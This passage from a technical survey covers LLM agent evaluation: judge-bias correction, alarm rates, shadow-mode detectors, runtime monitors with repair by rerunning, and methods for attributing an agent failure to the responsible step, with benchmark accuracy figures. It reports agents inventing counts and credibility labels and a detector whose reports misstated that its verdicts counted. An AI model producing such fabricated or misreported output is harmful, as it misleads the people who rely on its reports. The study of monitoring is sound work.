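A new version of the agent is more dangerous, because the shop will use the judge to decide whether it is better. Suppose 10% of runs fail under the old prompt. The judge flags 9.4% of runs, and the correction recovers the true rate of 10%. Under a new prompt, 12% of runs fail, but the failures are harder to spot, so the judge's recall drops from 60% to 40% and it flags only 8.1% of runs. Correcting with the old recall gives a failure rate of 7.7%, so the shop would mistake the worse prompt for an improvement and release it.

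*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. LLM judges graded two models' answers to exam questions, and the paper measured each judge's quality as recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When the judge's error rates on one model were applied to both, the corrected comparison confidently favored the wrong model. The judge's quality score is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a difference in error rates between the models distorts the result more when the judge is weaker.

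Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before comparing the models. This requires new labels, so a team that planned to reuse old ones saves less labeling than it hoped, at least until it has shown that its judge is stable.

The judge can change as well. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent updates by a model's provider and shifts in user inputs among the causes of drift. The shop should pin the judge's model version where the provider allows it, and rerun the judge every week on the same set of labeled runs. If the verdicts change, the judge has changed. But these runs are old, so the shop needs fresh labels to tell whether the judge still works on new traffic.

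### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of the shop's 10,000 daily runs fail. The judge catches 60 of the 100 failures, but it also flags 3.75% of the 9,900 sound runs, or about 371. Only about one in seven of the 431 alarms is real. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 36 hours of work each day and would not reveal the 40 failures the judge missed.

Raising the recall to 100% would help little, since there would be 100 real alarms and still 371 false ones. At the present recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.6% for half of the alarms to be real. A second judge could recheck the flagged runs. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, 36 real alarms and 14 false ones would remain. That ratio is much better, but the two judges together would catch only 36% of the failures. Judges also tend to make mistakes on the same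 runs, so more than 14 false alarms would probably remain.

It makes sense to page someone only for failures that need action within the hour, such as a large refund to the wrong account, and to detect those with narrow rules. The other flagged runs can go into a queue, where people read a sample of them.

The daily total of flags can help reveal a change in the failure rate even when single alarms aren't useful. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of flags rises from 431 to about 488. Chance moves the daily total by about 20 in either direction, so a jump of 57 would stand out. Real traffic also varies for reasons other than chance, so the shop should compare a Monday with other Mondays. A rise can also mean that the judge has changed rather than the agent.

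### A detector that had to earn its alarms

A team can test an evaluator in shadow mode, which means running it on live traffic before its verdicts have any effect. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tested a detector this way in the personal assistant whose 22 silent failures made up his first study. The detector reads the digests and reports that the assistant sends and looks for internal errors that a model has turned into believable text.

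The detector applies five fixed rules to every text, including one that checks for error codes and another that checks for repeated filler sentences. It makes no model calls unless a rule fires. When one does, an LLM judge reads the text and has to quote its evidence. A program drops any quotation that isn't in the text, and a verdict with no evidence left counts as a pass.

Wu first tested the rules on stored cases, where they caught all six known failures and flagged none of four sound texts. He then switched off each rule in turn, and each time the failure that depended on it went undetected. But the rules caught none of four invented failures of new kinds. Wu also reviewed 24 past incidents and found that 16 of them, such as a job that never ran, had left no sign in any text a user would read, so no detector of this type could have caught them.

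Before looking at the shadow data, Wu wrote down the conditions for letting the detector page him: no unrepaired recurring false alarms, either a confirmed catch or a period without verdicts, and almost no cost on quiet days. People who build a detector want to switch it on, and setting conditions in advance guards against that temptation. The first run raised a false alarm about star ratings, which many sources legitimately repeat. The alarm would have recurred every day, so Wu repaired the rule. The detector then ran for 26 days without a verdict.

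Wu switched the evaluator on in late July. It again gave no verdict in 12 recorded days, so its precision was zero divided by zero. Wu had committed in advance to reporting this as undefined rather than as a period without false alarms. By early October, the evaluator had gone another 56 recorded days without a verdict.

The detector had found nothing, but people found two defects in the kind of text it reads. In August, Wu noticed that a nightly digest had invented a credibility label for one source and upgraded another. None of the detector's five rules could catch this, so he added a sixth. He also noticed that the digest was drawing nearly all its citations from a single month. So far, the detector has been useful as protection against old failures coming back.

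Meanwhile, the detector had ten silent failures of its own. They include these:

| What went wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| The detector looked in the wrong place and read the output of three disabled jobs | 5 days |
| Its own automated tests wrote invented failures into its live records | About 2 months |
| Its launcher never loaded the setting that switches alarms on | Until Wu checked the switch before using it |
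| After the switch, its verdicts arrived too late to affect the score, though reports said that they counted | 1 day |
| It saw only the start of a healthy text and reported that the text was cut off | 1 report |

The detector didn't catch any of the ten failures in normal operation, although a remark in one of its reports gave Wu the first clue to one of them. People found the failures by checking the detector's reports, data and code. If Wu had switched the alarms on without testing the switch, the detector would have stayed in shadow mode and sent no alarms, just like a working detector that finds no problems. As in the first study, Wu and the model Claude both built and judged the system, but their failure log is fairly credible because it reflects badly on them.

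### Rerunning the runs that a check flags

When an alarm goes off during a run, the system can still go back and try again. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested both detection and repair. His statistical monitor learns from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like, including its wording, tool calls and timing. It adds up deviations from this pattern and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Checking a step takes less than a millisecond and requires no model call.

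The monitor did fairly well on failures that Dubey injected, particularly loops. It caught 48% to 100% of the loops, depending on the test set. It did badly on failures that arose on their own. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. Seven agents stopped without an answer, three made up a count, and one mixed unsupported material into its result. The monitor caught one of the three made-up counts, and it tended to rate the failed runs as less suspicious than the sound ones. Even after recalibration on healthy runs with the same settings, it raised false alarms on 36% of sound runs, which would be over 3,500 a day at the shop.

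A five-line check for a missing final answer caught all seven aborted runs with no false alarms. In a follow-up with 55 runs, Dubey planned to measure detection of made-up figures, but only two occurred. He had set a minimum of ten beforehand, so he made no claim about it. When he moved the monitor from one agent model to another, it ranked runs no better than chance and flagged 75% of the healthy ones. It worked again after retraining on the new model, so a team would have to retrain it with every change of model.

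Fixed checks were much better on tasks in which the agent gathers figures and states a total. One check recalculates the total from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. On 120 new runs, they caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 sound runs. With only 64 sound runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. Such checks are also possible only where code can work out the correct answer.

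These checks, not the statistical monitor, chose the runs for the repair experiment. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there with different instructions:

| Added instruction | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|
| None, only a fresh attempt | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
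| A request to check the work again | 36% |
| The check's finding, with the numbers | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

A language model rarely answers the same way twice, so the fresh attempt shows how much of the improvement comes from luck. After a correction for testing five instructions, only naming the failed check was clearly better than a fresh attempt. Giving the agent the numbers didn't help more, although 26 of the 55 hints contained the correct total, and Dubey doesn't explain why. Over all 120 runs in this experiment, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%. No correct run got worse, because the checks hadn't flagged any of them.

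The counts suggest that Dubey wrote the checks after studying these same runs, so the gain on new tasks would probably be a little smaller. The gain would also shrink with a less precise detector. With the shop's judge, the system would rerun 371 sound runs a day in order to retry 60 failed ones, and some of the sound ones would end worse than before.

Retrying is also harder once an agent has changed something. Dubey's agents only had to correct a number before anyone saw it. If the shop's agent has already cancelled the kettle, a rerun starts from a database without that order, and the agent may cancel the lamp as well. The shop would have to restore the order before the rerun, or run the check before the cancellation goes through.

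## What it means for one step to cause a failure

When an evaluator flags a run, the developer still has to find where the run went wrong. Failure attribution means naming the step that caused the failure and, if several agents took part, the agent responsible. Most research on it uses the definition proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced the Who&When dataset.

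### The decisive error

Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. To test whether the mistake caused the failure, one replaces the action with a correct one, keeps all earlier steps, and adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". This gives a modified run, $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

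or, in words, if the correction turns failure into success. A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang, Yin and colleagues take the earliest as the answer:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\,\}$$

For the run in which the shop agent cancelled a kettle instead of a lamp, the test gives these results:

| Step | Mistake? | Would correcting it save the run? |
|---|---|---|
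| 1. Fetches the list of orders | No | |
| 2. Looks up the kettle order | Yes | Yes, the agent would look up the lamp order and cancel it |
| 3. Looks up the cancellation rules | No | |
| 4. Cancels the kettle order | Yes | Yes, the agent could still go back and cancel the lamp order |
| 5. Says that it cancelled the lamp | Yes | Only if the agent can restore the kettle order |

Steps 2 and 4 are both decisive errors, and step 2 is the answer because it came first. A step counts only if it was a mistake. The agent could also have saved the run by going back to the list at step 3, but step 3 doesn't count because reading the rules wasn't a mistake. Without this condition, step 1 would be the answer for almost every failed run, because some other first action would nearly always have led to success.

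Now suppose the shop adds a second agent at step 3 to compare the order with the customer's request, and this checker wrongly approves the kettle. Correcting either the lookup or the check would save the run, so the earliest decisive error is still the lookup at step 2. But the shop added the checker because it expects some wrong lookups, so its developers may care more about the failure at step 3.

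In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, a definition that suits this case better. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that later step, which here is step 3. But their formula counts failure as inevitable only if every possible continuation fails. After the wrong approval, the first agent could still notice the kettle before cancelling it, so the formula gives step 4. The answer for this short run is step 2, 3 or 4, depending on the definition.

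### Imagined corrections and real ones

The annotators of Who&When read the records and imagined the corrections, and many automated methods do the same. *DeFA* (2026), for example, has a language model judge whether a correct alternative was feasible and would have prevented the failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to return the agent to the suspected point, make the change and let it continue.

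Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) did this in *TrajAudit* for part of RootSE, their dataset of 102 failed coding-agent runs. They drew 30 runs at random, replaced the labeled step in each with a corrected plan or code edit, and resumed the agent. All 30 runs then succeeded. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate starts at 89%, so the result is good evidence that correcting the labeled steps saves these runs. It doesn't show that those steps were the only ones worth correcting. A stronger test would also correct other steps and resume some runs without correction.

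Resuming a run is hard because the restored system has to behave as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

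A team would have missed the problem if it had checked only whether its copies agreed or compared only the final grades, which never differed in this experiment. It is still unknown whether such differences matter when a language model chooses the actions.

### Later steps and second errors

The instruction to adjust later steps "to ensure correctness" can be read in two ways, and both cause problems. If it means that every later step becomes correct, the definition is biased toward early steps. Suppose the shop agent misspells the customer's name in a search, gets no result, corrects the spelling, and then looks up the kettle. The misspelling did no harm, but if we correct it and assume that every later step goes right, the run succeeds, so the misspelling counts as the earliest decisive error.

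On a narrower reading, correcting a mistake changes only the later steps that depended on it. Correcting the misspelling then makes no difference, because the agent still looks up the kettle. But under this reading, some failed runs have no decisive error. Suppose a customer asks the shop to cancel a lamp and send a mirror to her mother, and the agent cancels the wrong order and changes the address on the wrong parcel. Either error is enough to make the run fail, so the run still fails if only one is corrected.

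Runs with more than one error are common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure in 34 of 95 failed runs. They didn't rerun the agents, so it's unclear in how many of these runs either fault alone would have caused the failure.

### Agents that behave differently each time

An agent may act differently when it repeats a step, so a single rerun proves little. In Dubey's repair experiment, 16% of wrong runs ended correctly when retried with no added instruction. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reruns each suspected step three times with a correction and treats the suspicion as confirmed if at least two reruns succeed. If the correction is useless but each rerun has a 16% chance of succeeding by luck, this rule would still confirm the suspicion about 7% of the time, or about 22%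 of the time if the chance is 30%.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead measures failure rates over many reruns. It keeps the steps before a chosen point, lets the same agent decide again from there, and compares the failure rate with the original result. But if the shop agent starts again at step 1, it also gets another chance to choose the right order at step 2. Step 1 therefore seems to matter even though nothing was wrong with it.

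Shah picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference. Suppose 80% of reruns from step 1 or step 2 succeed, but almost none from step 3 do, because the agent has already settled on the kettle. The answer is then step 2. If the shop has a checker that usually catches wrong orders, many reruns from step 3 will succeed too, and the answer becomes step 3. This seems sensible, but the same recorded run can then have a different answer if the checker gets worse.

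The run with the checker failed only because the lookup and the check both went wrong. Correcting either step saves the run, so each looks fully responsible when considered alone. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The method starts with both steps corrected, puts the original mistakes back one at a time, and assigns the blame to the step whose mistake makes the run fail. If the lookup's mistake goes back first, the run fails only once the check's mistake goes back too, so the check gets the blame. In the reverse order, the lookup gets it. Averaging over both orders gives each step half the blame.

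In an artificial test where two errors were both necessary for the failure and a third step was irrelevant, Shah's program gave the errors shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step a share of about 0. The total was 0.909, very close to the exact value of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples like this one.

Equal shares don't tell a developer how many errors to fix, though. The same calculation gives half the blame to each error in the run with the lamp and the mirror, where either error was enough to cause the failure. The shop has to fix both steps to prevent that kind of failure, but fixing one is enough when it takes both errors to cause the failure.

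### Several attempts in one run

Many agents make a new plan when the first one fails, so a single run can contain several attempts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe a Who&When run with four attempts. In the first, the agent tried to find a web page by scrolling, and in the second it used the site's calendar. It made different mistakes in each. During the second attempt, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent didn't report that the control was missing and clicked on something unrelated.

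Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule would select an error from the first attempt if correcting it would have led to the answer. But the calendar may have been the better approach, in which case the developer would gain more from fixing the second attempt. It's also unclear which agent to blame for the bad click, since one gave an impossible instruction and the other hid the problem.

### The first wrong turn

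Instead of asking which correction would save the run, one can ask where the run first departed from a sound state. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. For 88 Who&When runs, they compared this step with the decisive step that the dataset's annotators had chosen:

| Position of the first departure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the labeled decisive step | 37 |
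| At the same step | 40 |
| After it | 11 |

When the first departure came before the labeled step, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the labeled step. In most of the 11 runs where the departure came after the labeled step, that step was a real error, but the agents later repaired it and a different error caused the failure. As with the misspelled name, the error labeled as the cause did no lasting harm.

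The 37 earlier cases are more surprising. If a wrong plan led to the failure, correcting the plan should have saved the run, so by the formula the plan should be the earliest decisive error. One likely reason is that the annotation guideline doesn't follow the formula. It tells annotators to first choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then choose one of that agent's steps. Annotators can therefore pass over an early planning error and choose a more obvious error by the agent that browses the web.

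Another possible reason is annotation error. Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to read the runs and locate the first departures, and they have no human labels to check its results against, though they did review the 11 later cases by hand.

Their study also suggests that missed chances to recover are common. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. A developer could record the first error and the missed correction in separate fields, since both are useful.

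### How far people agree

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions that require research or using files and websites. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with a coordinator and specialized agents, and have up to 130 steps. Each label gives one agent, one step and an explanation of the mistake.

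Three experts divided the runs among themselves, and each marked the labels they were unsure of, between 15% and 30% of their total. They discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked one another's remaining labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Because only one expert labeled each run at first, the dataset has no measure of independent agreement across all its runs.

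Ma, Zhang and colleagues later reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the labels of 14 doubtful. Of those 14, nine had several attempts, five had unclear responsibility between agents, and seven had no clear error at the labeled step (some runs had more than one problem).

Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw records and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the agent labeled as responsible was not the coordinator. An earlier mistake may have contributed to the failure, but correcting it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crash.

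Other datasets do come with measures of agreement between independent annotators. Chen, Wang and colleagues built TraceElephant from 220 failed runs, including some by a coding agent. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. Their annotators also divided the runs among themselves at first, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs that got the independent labels needed to calculate alpha.

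Agreement was higher on RootSE, where two annotators independently labeled all 102 runs and reached a kappa of 0.78 on which step caused the failure. The runs average about 52 steps, so the annotators would rarely choose the same one by chance, and this kappa means they agreed on the step in roughly four out of five runs.

However, Wang, Xie and Huo had chosen runs whose failures were likely to have one clear cause. They started with 500 runs, removed those with ambiguous tasks or unfair tests, and kept only those that failed exactly one test. This last filter reduced the number from 364 to 102. A company can't discard its confusing failures, so its reviewers would probably agree less often.

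The lowest agreement comes from MP-Bench, which In, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Three experts independently reviewed 289 runs, which used the same two agent frameworks and question sources as Who&When. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a failure, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

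Some of this disagreement reflects different views of how to do the task. In one example, an agent writes code before searching the web. One analyst thinks the agent should have searched first and regards this as an error, while another finds it acceptable, and reading the trace further would not settle the question.

MP-Bench shows that experts differ greatly in what they count as an error, but the 16.2% doesn't measure whether they agree on the decisive one. The instructions asked them to judge whether each action was correct and to mark every repetition of a failure. All three could agree that step 2 caused the shop run to fail and still disagree about whether to mark step 5 as well. The share of runs in which all three marked at least one step in common would be more informative.

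### One answer or a ranked list

Some researchers have responded to this ambiguity by keeping a single answer and making the rules for choosing it more precise. Under RootSE's guideline, an agent exploring several ideas hasn't made an error until it settles on a wrong one. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a prompt that takes into account whether the agents later corrected an error, and breaks ties by choosing the first point that blocked recovery. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* compares how directly each one explains the failure.

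Precise rules make labels more consistent, but they don't show that the chosen step is the best one to fix. The rules also differ between papers that use the same labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses Who&When's 184 labels but defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. This drops the requirement that correcting the action would have made the run succeed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls step labels costly and often ambiguous, but assumes that one early decision caused each failure.

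MP-Bench instead ranks steps by how many experts marked them. This suits a developer repairing one run, who can start with the top-ranked step and then check the others. Naming a single step per failure is more convenient for counting how many failures begin at each kind of step, provided that the rule for choosing that step stays the same.

To compare a model's ranking with the experts', In, Kim and colleagues use a measure called nDCG. For the first five steps in the ranking, it is

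$$\text{nDCG@5} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

where $g_k$ is the value of the step in position $k$, which rises with the number of experts who marked it, and $D$ is the sum for the best possible ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose three experts mark step 2 of the shop run and one marks step 4, and each step's value is its number of marks. A model that lists step 4 first and step 2 second scores 0.80. If the test accepted only step 2 as the answer, the model's first choice would score 0.

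These are the scores on MP-Bench, in a version that gives extra weight to steps with broad agreement:

| | Hand-built system | Automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Every model did better than random, most by a wide margin, whereas step accuracy on Who&When had been close to random guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the earlier results came from assuming a single correct answer and not from a lack of ability in the models.

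The comparison can't support such a strong conclusion, because too much differed between the two benchmarks. The main Who&When results came from GPT-4o, an older model that is not in the MP-Bench table. MP-Bench also gave models an easier task, since they could list every error instead of committing to one, and its scoring gave partial credit. To isolate the effect of requiring a single answer, one would have to score the same models on the same runs both ways.

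The evidence that repeated sampling reveals different perspectives is also weak. Each model analyzed every run three times, normally with a setting that makes its answers vary. With that setting at zero, GPT-5.1's overall score stayed at 0.552 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 0.592 to 0.587. Qwen3-8B's fell more, from 0.455 to 0.389. Variation between samples therefore contributes little to the stronger models' scores.

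The review by Ma, Zhang and colleagues provides better evidence that doubtful labels lower the scores on Who&When. GPT-5 named the labeled step in 7% of attempts on the 14 doubtful runs and 53% on the 15 clear ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 24% and 44%. The samples are small, and the researchers noticed the problem while comparing the models' answers with the labels, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels the models missed.

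Low accuracy also has other causes. On the hand-built system's runs, numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidance to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% without changing any labels. Who&When also has a design flaw separate from the one In, Kim and colleagues blame, because it records what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its runs. On their own dataset, GPT-4o found the right step in 28% of runs when given the full record and 16% when given only the outputs.

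The assumption of a single answer probably explains part of the poor results, but nobody has shown that it explains most of them. Even on the runs with clear labels, GPT-5 named the wrong step almost half the time.

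## Methods for finding the responsible step, and their accuracy

The step accuracy of an attribution method is the share of failed runs in which it identifies the exact step that human annotators chose. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent, which is easier because a run has far fewer agents than steps.

### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o on their Who&When dataset. In the simplest, the model receives the whole log at once and identifies the responsible agent and step. In the step-by-step method, the model receives the log one step at a time and classifies whether the current step is a mistake, stopping at the first one it labels as a mistake. In the halving method, the model predicts which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

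| | Right agent | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Tokens per long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% | none |

The accuracy figures are averages over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. The short runs have at most ten steps and the long ones up to 130. The paper's two headline results come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent with 53.5% accuracy, while going step by step identified the responsible step with 14.2% accuracy. On the short runs, even the better methods were hardly more accurate than random guessing.

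The step-by-step search can stop too soon, at an early mistake that did no harm. The halving search can't recover from a wrong choice. It makes six choices in a run of 64 steps, so a model that makes each one correctly 80% of the time would reach the right step in 26% of runs. A model that reads the whole log at once has to find one step in a long text. Combining two methods helped somewhat. When GPT-4o first chose an agent from the whole log and then checked that agent's steps one by one, it found the right step in 12.3% of the long runs, using 149,177 tokens per run.

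Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52% for GPT-5.6 Terra on the short runs and 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. The paper doesn't state the size of its test set, but every score is a multiple of 1/63 for short runs and 1/28 for long ones, so the two results are probably 33 of 63 and 11 of 28. Their 95% intervals would then be 40% to 64% and 24% to 58%, which are too wide to rank the best models. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may also have seen some of its labels in training.

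*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, giving them the full log but not the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on average, finding the labeled step in 47% of Who&When's short runs and 21% of its long ones. It also found the labeled step in 52.5% of 400 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, which averaged 29 steps, and in 17% of 86 coding runs, which averaged 120. The customer-service runs are the most similar to the shop's, so a plain prompt to a good model might find the right step in about half of the shop's failures.

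### Following an error through the run

An error often shows up long after it enters a run. In an example from *DeFA*, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, the web agent fetched a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings, but it left out *Demon Slayer* and counted *Wonder Woman 1984* as part of the top ten. Step 19 only repeated the wrong count, giving the answer as five films instead of six. The table from step 12 was correct, so the error entered at step 16, which the annotators also chose as the responsible step.

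DeFA uses a language model to trace such paths. It links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, and divides long runs into segments. The model reads each segment in full, together with summaries of the others, and lists suspicious steps. It then traces the source of the information used in each suspicious step and checks whether later steps used or corrected the result. Finally, it compares the suspicious steps and judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. DeFA makes about nine model calls per run.

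With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When runs, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods using the same model. When the researchers kept the same candidates but removed the links between them from the final comparison, accuracy fell to 40.2%, which suggests that the links help. The candidates included the labeled step in 83% of runs, so the final choice remains the weakest stage. In runs with 33 or more steps, accuracy was only 17%.

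*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of how the task should go. A model writes this description from the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, before it sees any of the steps. This helps expose an early mistake when the later steps are consistent with it. In the shop run, for example, every action after step 2 makes sense for an agent that is cancelling a kettle order. The description would include looking up the lamp order, so step 2 would stand out.

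FALAT then labels how the suspicious steps are linked. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it or introduce a new error. If the later step only builds on an error, FALAT blames the earlier step instead. If it corrects the error, the earlier step is no longer a candidate. The model examines up to three remaining candidates and compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

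The highest accuracy was 46.0% on short runs, with MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on long runs, with DeepSeek V3.2. In tests with GPT-5.4 Mini, removing the link labels lowered accuracy from 42% to 37% on short runs and from 22% to 19% on long ones, though the drop on long runs amounts to only about two runs. Removing the independent description lowered accuracy on short runs but made no difference on long ones, where one would expect the description to matter most.

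*DeFA* also reports a much higher score, 80%, on Who&When Pro, a dataset whose creators inserted errors into runs. But these errors seem far easier to find. GLM-5.2 scored 70% on this dataset when it read the whole log at once, compared with 18% on the original Who&When. DeFA is therefore unlikely to score 80% on failures that arose naturally.

### Checking steps against rules and evidence

AgentRx checks each step against explicit rules, such as a tool's requirements, and gives the confirmed violations to a judge that identifies the decisive step. A developer can verify a violation more easily than a model's overall assessment of a run. In the shop example, a rule that the agent must read the cancellation policy before cancelling would identify the error in the run with the made-to-order rug, while the kettle's cancellation broke no such rule.

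In *DeFA*'s tests on Who&When with three models, AgentRx found the right step in 36% to 40% of runs, about twice as many as the models found by reading the whole log at once. In tests by Qi and colleagues, AgentRx scored 36% on the customer-service runs, while plain prompts to the seven models scored between 42% and 53%. This is surprising because customer service has written policies, which should suit AgentRx's checks. One likely reason is that 46% of the decisive errors in these runs contradicted something earlier in the run, such as a tool result, rather than the task instructions.

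Qi and colleagues' own method, TrajDebug, looks for contradictions of both kinds. For each suspected error, the model has to quote the wrong statement and the text it contradicts. In the shop run, it would quote the lookup of the kettle order and the customer's request to cancel the lamp. The model then drops any error that the agent later corrected, unless the correction took up more than half of the run.

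TrajDebug averaged 34% accuracy over seven sets of runs, compared with 31% for a plain prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 400 customer-service runs, it found the right step in one more run than Gemini did. Its lead was larger on the long coding runs, where it found the right step in 21 of 86 and Gemini found it in 15. But on Who&When's long runs, a plain prompt to Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28% and TrajDebug 22%. The extra work may be worthwhile for very long runs, but there is little sign that it is for a service like the shop's.

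### Fuller traces and selective reading

Some errors can't be located without the inputs that Who&When leaves out. Suppose the shop's log includes the agent's lookup of order 4471 but omits the list of orders it had just received. The agent's output would look the same whether the list correctly described 4471 as a kettle, which would make the mistake the agent's, or described it as a lamp, which would make it the tool's.

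To measure the effect of missing information, Chen, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the traces in their TraceElephant benchmark. The judge was an agent that could open different parts of a trace, and it knew the correct answer to each task:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
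| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The 76% improvement the paper reports is relative, describing the rise from 17% to 30%. That is still a large gain for a change that doesn't require a better model, and most of it comes from the inputs. This is another reason for the shop to store tool results and prompts.

But a fuller trace is also longer, and Wang, Xie and Huo found that tool output makes up about 75% of the text in their coding runs. Their method, TrajAudit, therefore hides tool output at first, except code changes and passages with words such as "error" or "exception". A model reads the failed test and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. An investigating agent then reads the shortened log and opens hidden output when it needs more evidence.

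TrajAudit with Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right step in 52% of the 102 runs in its own RootSE dataset, compared with 24.5% for reading the whole log at once. TrajAudit used 138,000 tokens per run. Its accuracy did not fall on the longest runs, where it was 55%, although this group seems to contain only 20 runs.

These results would probably be worse on the shop's failures. In RootSE's "without reference" setting, the method doesn't see a correct code change, but it still gets the test and the error message. Accuracy dropped to 34% without the initial guess based on them. The shop has no failed test to start from, and the word "kettle" would be in hidden output because the lookup raised no error.

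### Trained models

A team can also train a model to find the responsible step. AgenTracer trains its model on failed runs in which the faulty step is known, because the researchers either inserted a fault or replayed the run with corrections. According to the scores that Rafi and colleagues quote, its 8-billion-parameter model found the right step in 37% of Who&When's short runs and 21% of the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 39% and 19% with a plain prompt. Training made a small model about as accurate as a large one from 2025, but newer large models have scored higher.

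In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train their method, OAT, only on successful runs, because labeled failures are expensive. OAT uses activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. A small network learns how these activations usually change from step to step. In a failed run, OAT flags the steps that deviate most from this pattern as possible causes of the failure.

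Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on about 80 successful runs of a tool-using agent, then tested it on failed runs from the same source. The task was to find every step that contributed to the failure. OAT's F1 score was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. Scoring a run took 7 to 16 milliseconds, plus about a second on two large GPUs if the activations weren't already stored.

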